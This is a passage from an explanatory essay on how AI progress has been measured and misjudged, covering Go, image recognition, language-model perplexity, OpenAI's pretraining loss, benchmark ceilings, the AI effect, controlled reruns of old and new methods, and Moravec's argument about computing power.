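The first part favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Suppose that $c=1$ and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has won 60 games out of 80 and move B 10 out of 20. A scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries A again. If A loses that game, its score drops to 0.979, just below B's 0.980, and the program tries B next. The program therefore spends most of its effort on good moves without permanently abandoning the others.

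| Year | Result | Handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Müller beat Many Faces of Go | 29 stones |
| 2008 | MoGo, on a supercomputer, beat the professional Kim Myungwan | 9 stones |
| 2012 | Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki | 4 stones |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone, Coulom's program, beat the professional Yoda Norimoto | 4 stones |
| 2015 | AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 | None |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 | None |

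Between 2008 and 2012, the handicap Go programs needed against professionals fell by five stones in under four years. Extrapolating that trend would have put them level with professionals in early 2015, only a few months before they got there. But programs still needed four stones in 2014, and Coulom told Wired that year that beating a top player without a handicap might take another ten years, when in fact it took less than two.

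DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One learned to suggest moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who was winning, a judgement that nobody had been able to write down. Coulom's forecast was sensible for the method he had invented, which had stalled. The straight line from 2012 gave almost the right date only because the neural networks made up the difference.

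### Image recognition

Researchers kept changing the test for recognising objects in photographs, so there was no long record like that of chess. A common test in the early 2000s was Caltech-101, which had about 9,000 pictures sorted into 101 categories such as pianos and starfish. Early programs classified fewer than a fifth of the test pictures correctly, but by 2006 the best classified about two-thirds correctly.

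This apparently very fast progress was on easy pictures. Most showed a single object in the middle, at a similar size and angle, against a plain background. Some vision researchers warned in 2006 that programs could do well on such pictures but be of little use on ordinary photographs.

The PASCAL contests, held every year from 2005 to 2012, were harder. Programs had to find every example of up to 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes and draw a box around each. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley wrote in 2013 that "it is generally acknowledged that progress has been slow" on this test between 2010 and 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems and varying successful methods. This is a rare record of specialists' shared opinion about their field's pace on a specific test over specific years, and the opinion was correct.

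The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used far more pictures. It had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, many as specific as a breed of dog. A program could offer five labels for each test picture, and its answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Change in percentage points | Proportion of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
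| 2011 | 25.8% | −2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 15.3% | −10.5 | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | −3.6 | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | −5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | −3.1 | 46% |

AlexNet's improvement was more than four times the previous year's. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the contest would have recorded no progress that year. But a single earlier change can't show what was normal. The last column shows that the winners in 2014 and 2015 removed as large a proportion of errors as AlexNet did, so AlexNet marked the start of a faster period and was not just a lucky jump. The 2015 winner had a lower error rate than Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had trained himself on the categories and got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong.

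Not all specialists immediately accepted that the 2012 result was important. Girshick and colleagues recalled a vigorous debate at that year's contest workshop about whether it would carry over to PASCAL. They showed that it did by building a detector around a network first trained on ImageNet. The detector raised the best score on the 2012 PASCAL test from about 40 to 53.3, after years of little improvement.

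AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarises Grace's 2013 report as finding that machine learning's progress in percentage accuracy had been "steeply diminishing" for decades, although some vision tasks had recently improved faster. Those recent gains in vision turned out to matter more than the longer trend.

### Language modelling

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. Suppose a model gives the four words, in order, probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.01. Multiplied together these make 0.00001, and the perplexity is

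$$\left(\frac{1}{0.1\times0.05\times0.2\times0.01}\right)^{1/4}=100{,}000^{1/4}\approx 17.8$$

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 18 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which here is 2.88 using the natural logarithm, or 4.15 bits using base 2. Halving the perplexity lowers the base-2 figure by one bit per word.

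In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM reported that their n-gram model, with counts taken from more than 500 million words, needed 1.75 bits per character, including spaces and punctuation, on a standard million-word collection of ordinary English. They invited others to beat this figure. There was room to do so, since Shannon had calculated in 1951, from people's guesses at the next letter, that the lowest possible figure was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

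Nine years later Joshua Goodman, at Microsoft, combined the known improvements to such models in "A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling". Together they cut perplexity by 38% to 50%, depending on the amount of training text. The title is a pun, because a 50% cut is one bit. Speech recognition errors fell by only 8.9%. In a longer version of the paper, Goodman argued that there was no hope of practical reductions in those errors from better language models. Researchers knew how to beat simple counts of three-word sequences, but in his view none of the improvements justified the extra computing and complexity.

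Goodman was right about the methods he had tested, but at almost the same time Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network that had about 24% lower perplexity than the best word-count model on the text IBM had used. Five passes through a larger collection took three weeks on 40 processors, so Goodman's complaint about the computation required applied even more strongly to the neural network.

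Later records on a collection of Wall Street Journal articles known as the Penn Treebank show what happened when the cost stopped mattering so much:

| Model | Year | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, with the best method of the 1990s | Measured in 2012 | 141 |
| Recurrent neural network | 2012 | 125 |
| Larger recurrent network | 2014 | 78 |
| Improved recurrent network | 2017 | 57 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 36 |
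| GPT-3 | 2020 | 20.5 |

The total gain from top to bottom is 2.8 bits per word, nearly three times what Goodman got by combining a decade of ideas. All the models had to predict words from the same articles, but the comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned from vast amounts of other text and the earlier models only from the collection itself. GPT-2 also scored 0.93 bits per character on a large sample of Wikipedia, well within Shannon's range, though Wikipedia may be easier to predict than IBM's text.

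### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers now train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Log-perplexity after pretraining is called pretraining loss. Companies had mostly kept these figures secret, but on November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use such figures to compare models and set shared safety limits.

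Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's test results for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Two straight lines fit the results best. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. By this fit, more than half of the improvement since 2022 came in the last nine months.

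The factor of seven depends as much on the slow years as on the fast ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and collected two years of research gains at once. If so, the slope since February partly reflects a backlog and should flatten when OpenAI has worked through it. Nine months of data is still too little to distinguish this from a lasting acceleration.

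Mowshowitz also reports two doubts about the measurement. One is that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The other is that GPT-4o divides text into fragments, called tokens, differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the chart accounts for this. If a model's log-perplexity on a passage totals 60, the average is 2.4 per token when the passage is divided into 25 tokens and 3.0 when it is divided into 20, although the model predicts the passage equally well. The newer method generally produces fewer tokens, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a sharp fall two years later.

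Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of the progress in language models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on an index of capabilities as 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose over time at about half the speed of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

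Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. These models appeared during a period of almost three years, up to the end of 2025, when AI would have seemed stuck judging by OpenAI's language-modelling loss alone.

### How benchmarks mislead about pace

A steady rise in ability can look like decades of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough. The Swedish chess ratings, put into the Elo formula, give the share of points that the best program for an ordinary computer should have taken from Kasparov at his peak rating of 2851:

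| End of year | Program's rating | Expected share of points against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 2% |
| 1996 | 2337 | 5% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 20% |
| 2004 | 2800 | 43% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 90% |

Programs gained about the same number of rating points from 1990 to 1996 as from 2000 to 2004, but the earlier gain raised the expected share by 3 percentage points and the later one by 23. These figures are rough because the programs earned most of their ratings against each other. Someone who followed only matches with champions would have seen almost no progress until the late 1990s. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, and for most of that time they could not beat the champion.

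People who use AI for work also notice such thresholds. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, felt that two models released in late 2025 were only incremental improvements but had crossed "an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

A maximum score creates the opposite illusion, making steady progress look as if it is slowing. A program with 98% accuracy can gain at most two more points, however much better it becomes, but the effect begins well before that. If a program halves its errors every three years, its accuracy might go from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, even though errors keep falling at the same rate. This may explain some of the "steeply diminishing" progress that Grace found in machine learning. It can't explain the results on PASCAL, where programs stalled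 at less than half the maximum score.

Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, but ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses an argument that no player will get far past 4000. A rating rises only when a player scores better than expected against rated opponents, and a program that already wins or draws every game has little room to do that.

AI models now reach benchmark ceilings very quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. According to Willison, the same model scored only 42.4% on a related test, ExploitGym, so the perfect score is a poor measure of how much is left to learn. He also notes that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software, which saves its reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7% with the test's standard software. Kinniment, Shetty and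 colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The hardest error to correct comes from tasks that nobody measured. In 2012, benchmarks covered labelling photographs, transcribing telephone calls and predicting words in newspaper articles. No widely used test asked a program to write working software from a description in plain English, or to learn a new task from two or three examples in a prompt, because no program could do either well enough to be worth testing. Perplexity, the measure used for word prediction, in a sense measured the ingredients of both abilities, but no one could tell that from the score. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level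 of loss. Anyone who used the 2012 benchmarks to judge how far AI had to go was therefore missing some of the abilities that came to matter most.

Choosing tests after the results are known biases the record towards fast progress. Grace's report includes times for logic puzzles in which a program looks for true and false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. One puzzle took the best program 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, but the expert who collected these examples had picked them to illustrate fast progress. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, where the organisers chose the puzzles beforehand, the time needed fell by an average of 19% a year. Progress may have slowed between the two periods, but a gap that large is a reason to be wary of examples chosen because they are impressive.

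### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a task AI once a machine can do it. A popular version, which Hofstadter attributed to the programmer Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If people do this, they will count the field's failures but not its successes, so it will seem slow no matter how fast it moves.

The reaction to Deep Blue fits this effect well, as does the way dictation software and cheque readers entered ordinary use without improving AI's reputation. The effect probably explains part of what the public thought.

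The effect explains much less of what specialists thought, because it applies only to solved problems, and of the four tasks here only chess was solved by 2012. Go programs still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals, the best PASCAL detectors missed a large share of objects, and language models could not write a coherent paragraph. Hut, Girshick and Goodman were describing unsolved problems when they called these fields far behind, stuck or hopeless.

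Speech researchers in Moore's surveys and the researchers Hanson asked about subfields also reported slow progress. The definition of the task was fixed in both cases, so they could not have discounted progress by redefining the goal.

The timing is also hard to explain, because Tesler's remark dates from around 1970, which makes the habit about as old as the complaint of slow progress it is supposed to explain, yet that complaint faded after 2012. Since then machines have learned to label photographs, transcribe speech and translate, and most people still call these programs AI. The habit seems to depend on whether the label helps or hurts commercially. In 1997 the term was bad for business, and IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use AI. DeepMind had no reason to deny that AlphaGo used AI in 2016, although AlphaGo also played only one game.

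## Experiments that rerun old and new methods under equal conditions

Benchmark records show that scores rose, but seldom why. The top chess rating jumped in 2008, for example, but a stronger program and faster test machines both arrived that year. Published gains are also open to bias because the people reporting a new method choose what to compare it with. A rerun can address both problems by giving an old method and a new one the same data, the same machine or the same opponent, and measuring the remaining difference.

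In the 2000s a few researchers reran old and new methods under equal conditions and used the results to argue that their own subfields had advanced much less than the literature suggested. Others later used such experiments to find out how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from faster machines.

### Hand's case against complex classifiers

A classifier assigns each case to a group, such as good or bad credit risks, after training on cases whose group is known. Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that in this area "progress is far less than it appears". He picked ten standard data sets at random and compared the lowest published error rate for each with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

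Hand's yardstick was the error rate $m_0$ from always guessing the commonest group. If the linear method has error rate $m_L$ and the best method $m_T$, the linear method achieves this share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{share}=\frac{m_0-m_L}{m_0-m_T}$$

The table gives five of the ten data sets. The last column is not in Hand's table but follows from his figures.

| Data set | Guessing | Linear method | Best published | Linear method's share | Linear method's errors per error of the best |
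|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| DNA splice sites | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

The share ranged from 85% to 100% across all ten, so seventy years of newer methods had added at most 15% of the possible improvement.

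Hand also argued that this remainder often disappears in practice, and tested this on records of personal loans that a British bank had made between 1993 and 1997. He trained the linear method and a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, on 2,500 early customers, then applied both to later customers in order. The tree did better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer because the people applying for loans had changed. The loans lasted two years, so by the time the bank knew which of the first customers had repaid and could start using the tree, it would have reached roughly the 40,000th customer and the tree's advantage would have been gone.

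The journal printed replies from four specialists. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that comparisons of methods are often biased, since inventors know best how to get good results from their own inventions. He said he ignores the winner of such studies and looks at how the other methods rank. But he disagreed with Hand's reading of the table, because the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the data sets. If one machine that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, even if both machines are far better than guessing. Friedman thought that support-vector machines and methods that combine many classifiers were major advances, and that dismissing them was "at best premature".

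Stine (2006), in another *Comment*, pointed out that cutting errors from 8.3% to 1.4% might be worth a lot of money. He had expected more examples of complex models failing in real use, and gave one of his own. A classifier he had helped build to pick promising job applicants worked on past data, but two years passed before anyone knew which recruits had succeeded. By then the economy, the applicants and the application form had changed. Gayler's *Comment* (2006) added that credit scoring, Hand's speciality, favours simple techniques by its nature.

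The fourth reply, Holte's *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), tested how general Hand's pattern of diminishing returns was. Holte compared one-question and two-question decision trees on fifteen data sets. The second question usually helped less than the first, as Hand would expect, but on four data sets it helped more. On one of the four, a set of chess endgames, accuracy rose from 52% with no questions to 66% with one and 87% with two.

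In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted Friedman's way of counting for zip codes, where the task hardly changes from year to year. He still distrusted it for problems that change over time, where a small shift in the population could cancel even a tenfold cut in a tiny error rate. He also explained that he had relied on published figures because critics could have said he was bad at using the complex methods if he had run them himself.

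Hand and Friedman agreed on nearly all the facts. Hand's argument holds for loans and recruitment, while Friedman's holds for reading zip codes. Hand guessed that the next big advance would come from "more powerful data storage and processing ability", and he never said that progress would stay slow.

### Ten years of text search

Since the early 1990s, researchers have been able to test search programs on shared collections from an evaluation called TREC. Each collection contains documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered the results published on these collections at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the scores had not risen over the decade. In a companion paper,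 *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, they wrote that "a decade of development has not, it appears, led to better systems."

The cause was weak baselines. A baseline is the existing system that a researcher compares a new idea with, and many of these were worse than the middling entries in the original TREC contests. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the best program of 1998 scored 0.30. Over the next ten years, five groups each publish an improvement:

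| Year | Baseline | With the new idea | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 2002 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 14% |
| 2004 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 2006 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 2008 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 14% |

None of the five programs has matched the 0.30 scored in 1998, so the subfield has made no progress, even though every published number is correct. A reader who assumed that each group built on the last would multiply the gains, get a total gain of 88%, and expect the best program of 2008 to score about 0.56.

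Putting all five ideas into the 1998 program might not help much either. For example, one idea might add synonyms to a query, so that a search for "car" also finds "automobile", and another might add words that are common in the first few documents found. If both mainly find the same missed documents, using both gains little more than using one, and a strong program may already do something similar. Armstrong and colleagues found that improvements sometimes add up, but not always.

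Scores from 1994 and 2005 can't be compared directly, because the documents and queries changed and some collections are harder than others. For *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009), Armstrong and colleagues also ran the same five publicly available search programs, in seventeen configurations, on nine collections from those years. They used these programs' scores to measure how hard each collection was. If the programs average 0.25 on an old collection and 0.20 on a new one, an entry scoring 0.30 on the old collection is as good as one scoring 0.24 on the new, since both beat the programs by 20%. By this measure, neither the best entries nor the typical ones had improved.

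Researchers across a whole subfield could miss this because they mostly reported only their own experiments. In related work on language, papers usually reprinted the best earlier results, which made a weak baseline easy to spot.

The finding covers only searches of fixed collections by the words in the documents, not commercial web search, which could also use links and records of what people clicked. Performance may also have plateaued partly because there was little room left to improve, which would make the plateau less of a failure. When researchers compared BM25, a standard ranking formula of the 1990s, with people doing the same job, the two performed about equally well.

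### Old solvers on new machines

Classifiers and search programs are judged by their accuracy. For many other tasks speed matters more, and a faster machine can easily be mistaken for a better method. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated the effects of hardware and method by running old SAT solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one.

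SAT, short for satisfiability, is the true-or-false logic puzzle that Grace's 2013 report also timed. Solvers of the early 1990s guessed values one at a time, followed the consequences, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. From the late 1990s, solvers also learned from each contradiction. Suppose a solver guesses values for A, B, C and D, and A and D can't both be true. An older solver may reach this contradiction again for each of the four combinations of B and C. A newer one works out that A and D caused it, adds a condition that they can't both be true, and never tries that pair again. With twenty irrelevant guesses in between instead of two, this could save a million repetitions.

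Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019. They ran each solver on 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem, on both a 1999 home computer and a server bought in 2019. The table shows the average number of problems solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one, by 94 problems to 80. But the two groups tied at 124 when a problem counted as solved if any of a group's three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that methods had contributed at least as much as hardware.

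Their figures also show why dividing the gain between computers and solvers can mislead. Starting from 53 problems solved, the new computer alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41, for a sum of 68, but together they add 138. About half of the total gain therefore comes from having both at once, and it makes no sense to credit that half to either one.

The result depends heavily on which old solvers were tested. All three in the comparison already learned from contradictions. Satz, a 1998 solver of the older type, which doesn't learn this way, solved 7 problems on the old computer and 9 on the new one, a gain of two from twenty years of faster hardware. Donald Knuth's solvers make a cleaner comparison because he wrote both types in the same style. His basic solver of the older type solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his learning solver solved 31 and 98.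 However, simplifying the problems beforehand raised the older type's score on the new computer to 45.

New solvers also suit new computers. MapleSat, which won the 2019 contest, solved 195 problems on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, where it fell far behind two rivals it had narrowly beaten on the new one. The test also includes only old solvers that survived, and Fichte and colleagues compared looking for twenty-year-old programs to "digging through a burnt library".

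### Chess programs out of their time

Chess is a good second case because ratings put all programs on one scale. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed testing whether new chess programs are really better or merely fitted to newer machines. Hippke took up the question in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. He limited the number of positions it could examine per move to what older computers could manage.

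Slowing the program down hardly hurt it at first. It was rated 3302 when it examined 17 million positions per move, and halving that number cost it only 14 points. At the bottom of the range, going from 8,500 positions to 4,300 cost 335 points. On a home computer of 1997, Hippke estimated, Stockfish 8 would have played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better methods were worth roughly ten years of hardware. (His first attempt, *Measuring hardware overhang*, had put Stockfish at Kasparov's level on a 1994 machine.)

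IBM's special chips were therefore not strictly necessary to beat Kasparov in 1997, but nobody then knew how to write a program that could win without them. The better method came partly from faster hardware, because Stockfish's developers test changes by running thousands of quick games, which would have taken far longer on the machines of 1997.

Hippke (2021) ran the opposite test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, playing Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which implies a gap of about 941 points and a rating of 2689 for Rebel. Its rating on a computer of its own time was 2415, so modern hardware added 274 points. Hardware therefore accounted for 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its old computer and Stockfish on the server, and methods accounted for 77%.

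Over a shorter period, from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021, Hippke attributed half of the 379-point gain to hardware. Extra speed adds fewer and fewer points for a given program, so methods account for a larger share of the gain over longer periods. He concluded that "a fixed percentage is not a good answer."

### How typical are SAT and chess?

Katja Grace recommended this kind of rerun in 2013. For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* she mostly had to work from records, estimating hardware's contribution and subtracting it from the total. The six domains were Boolean satisfiability (SAT), games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Gains from better methods were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

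Grace's best-controlled example is CPLEX, a commercial program for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. In a test of the versions released between 1991 and 2007 on the same 1,852 practical problems, apparently on one computer, better methods alone roughly doubled the speed each year. But she warned that this area had attracted attention because it was improving so fast.

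Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, offer a check on that bias. They collected published methods for 113 kinds of computing problem and worked out how many steps each method needs, rather than rerunning programs. About half of the problems had seen little or no improvement, while 14% had seen enormous improvement. Researchers could therefore honestly report decades of stagnation or a revolution, depending on which problem they worked on.

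Machine learning fits poorly into either kind of study because most of its gains are in accuracy, and a more accurate method may also need far more data and computing. AI Impacts later noted in its summary of Grace's findings that machine learning had generally progressed faster since 2013.

### LeCun's 1989 digit reader, rebuilt

In a 2013 email, Yann LeCun wrote that AlexNet used "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop", plus a few tricks and a very efficient program for graphics chips. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy measured how much three decades of tricks improved one of LeCun's networks.

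Karpathy chose the zip-code reader that LeCun and colleagues described in 1989, an ancestor of the cheque reader. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 small pictures of digits. The original network took three days to train on a workstation, while his version took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. The 1989 network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits and the rebuilt one misread 82, close enough to suggest that he had copied it fairly well.

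Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, keeping the network about the same size:

| Cumulative change | Digits wrong out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring errors during training | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Extra copies of the pictures, shifted by up to one dot | 43 |
| Random switching-off of units during training, and a simpler formula for each unit's output | 32 |

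Modern methods alone cut the errors by 61%. But the final version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken about twelve days on the original workstation in 1989.

To find out what data could do, he trained on 50,000 pictures instead of 7,291:

| | 7,291 pictures | 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 wrong | 54 wrong |
| Modern methods | 32 wrong | 24 wrong |

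Seven times as much data cut the old network's errors by 34% and the modern one's by 25%. The modern methods and the extra data together removed 71% of the old network's errors. If the two effects had been independent, about 21 errors would have remained instead of 24, but a difference of three misread digits could easily be due to chance.

Karpathy judged every change on the same 2,007 digits, so he may have favoured changes that happened to suit them, a flaw Hand would have recognised. He also knew which ideas had worked. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find these few among many that failed, and each attempt would have taken several days.

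After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Several famous later inventions help only in much larger networks. A miniature transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worse than the old design. He concluded that going much further would have required a bigger network, and so a bigger computer.

His figures also put the dispute between Hand and Friedman in a new light. Always guessing the commonest digit gives an error rate of about 89%. The rebuilt 1989 network has an error rate of 4.1%, and the best version 1.2%, so by Hand's formula the old network had already achieved

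$$\frac{89-4.1}{89-1.2}\approx 97\%$$

of the possible improvement. By that measure, the next 33 years of research and a sevenfold increase in data were worth 3%. By Friedman's, they removed seven errors in ten.

### Why stalled subfields did not settle the pace of AI

Armstrong and colleagues remained right about text search for ten years. In 2018 the search researcher Jimmy Lin complained that papers on ranking documents with neural networks were again reporting gains over weak baselines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) tested the complaint. It surveyed results on one popular test collection and found no upward trend; the best scores were about a decade old. It also added five neural methods to a strong baseline, and only one improved it significantly. By the end of 2019, however, Lin had publicly withdrawn his scepticism, because search programs built on BERT, a language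 model from Google, were making clear gains over strong baselines. Google had trained BERT on general text, not specifically to rank search results, and no study of ranking methods could have predicted an advance from outside the subfield.

Hand was largely right about the problems he studied, which were mostly tables of measurements. In his reply to the critics, he suggested that simple methods do so well on them because people include measurements they already expect to help, so each one tends to help predict the outcome on its own. A borrower's income, for example, helps predict whether the loan will be repaid. The brightness of one dot in a photograph is almost useless for telling whether the picture shows a cat, and a weighted sum of all the dots' brightnesses does little better than guessing. The people who compiled Hand's tables had already done the difficult work of deciding what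 to measure. Deep learning's great successes came in vision and speech, where the network learned to do that work itself.

In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables beat carefully tuned combinations of decision trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, generalised more than Hand did. He thought that programs for language and vision tended to level off well below human ability. His example was extracting facts from news stories. In 1979 a program written by one student got about 40% of them right, and some 35 years later the best programs got around 65%. Davis warned that the two figures weren't strictly comparable. He also said that he was describing what people could do "in the current state of things", which soon changed.

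A rerun that is too small can also underrate a method. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined an earlier estimate that better methods had made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important inventions from small models one at a time, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the missing gain appeared only when they compared models of increasing size. The transformer's advantage over the recurrent networks that came before it grew as both received more computing, so an accurate comparison on a small machine would have shown only a modest improvement.

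## Computing power and data: why ideas from the 1980s and 1990s paid off late

In the late 1990s, many veteran AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that they were extrapolating from a misleading period. He thought AI had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because the computers running its programs had not become faster.

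### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. The standard machine of the 1970s, the PDP-10, ran at just under 1 MIPS. So did the workstations of the mid-1980s, which cost about $10,000 each, and by 1990 a $1,000 home computer was as fast. Computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful since 1960, but AI laboratories had used the gain to buy cheaper machines for more people. The speed available to one program then rose quickly, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. A later version of Moravec's chart, in *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

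The reason was partly money and partly a belief that faster computers weren't needed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the field lacked the necessary theory. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available. If it depended on the typical computer, the field could have sped up by dismissing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec needed to show how fast the best machines had been between 1960 and 1990. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each computer 100 times as powerful, a gain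 that would have come anyway with about seven years of waiting, and would have ruined the field's political support. He had also tried a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, in 1992. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

Hanson's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that many AI researchers had avoided Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) because they seemed to need big computers. These researchers had instead chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both enormous speed and enormous knowledge. Machines later got their knowledge by training on text, which takes a great deal of computing, so the limits on computing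 power and knowledge were much less separate than either man assumed.

### The later records of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train 123 notable learning systems. They found that the number doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, leaving out a group of exceptionally large models.

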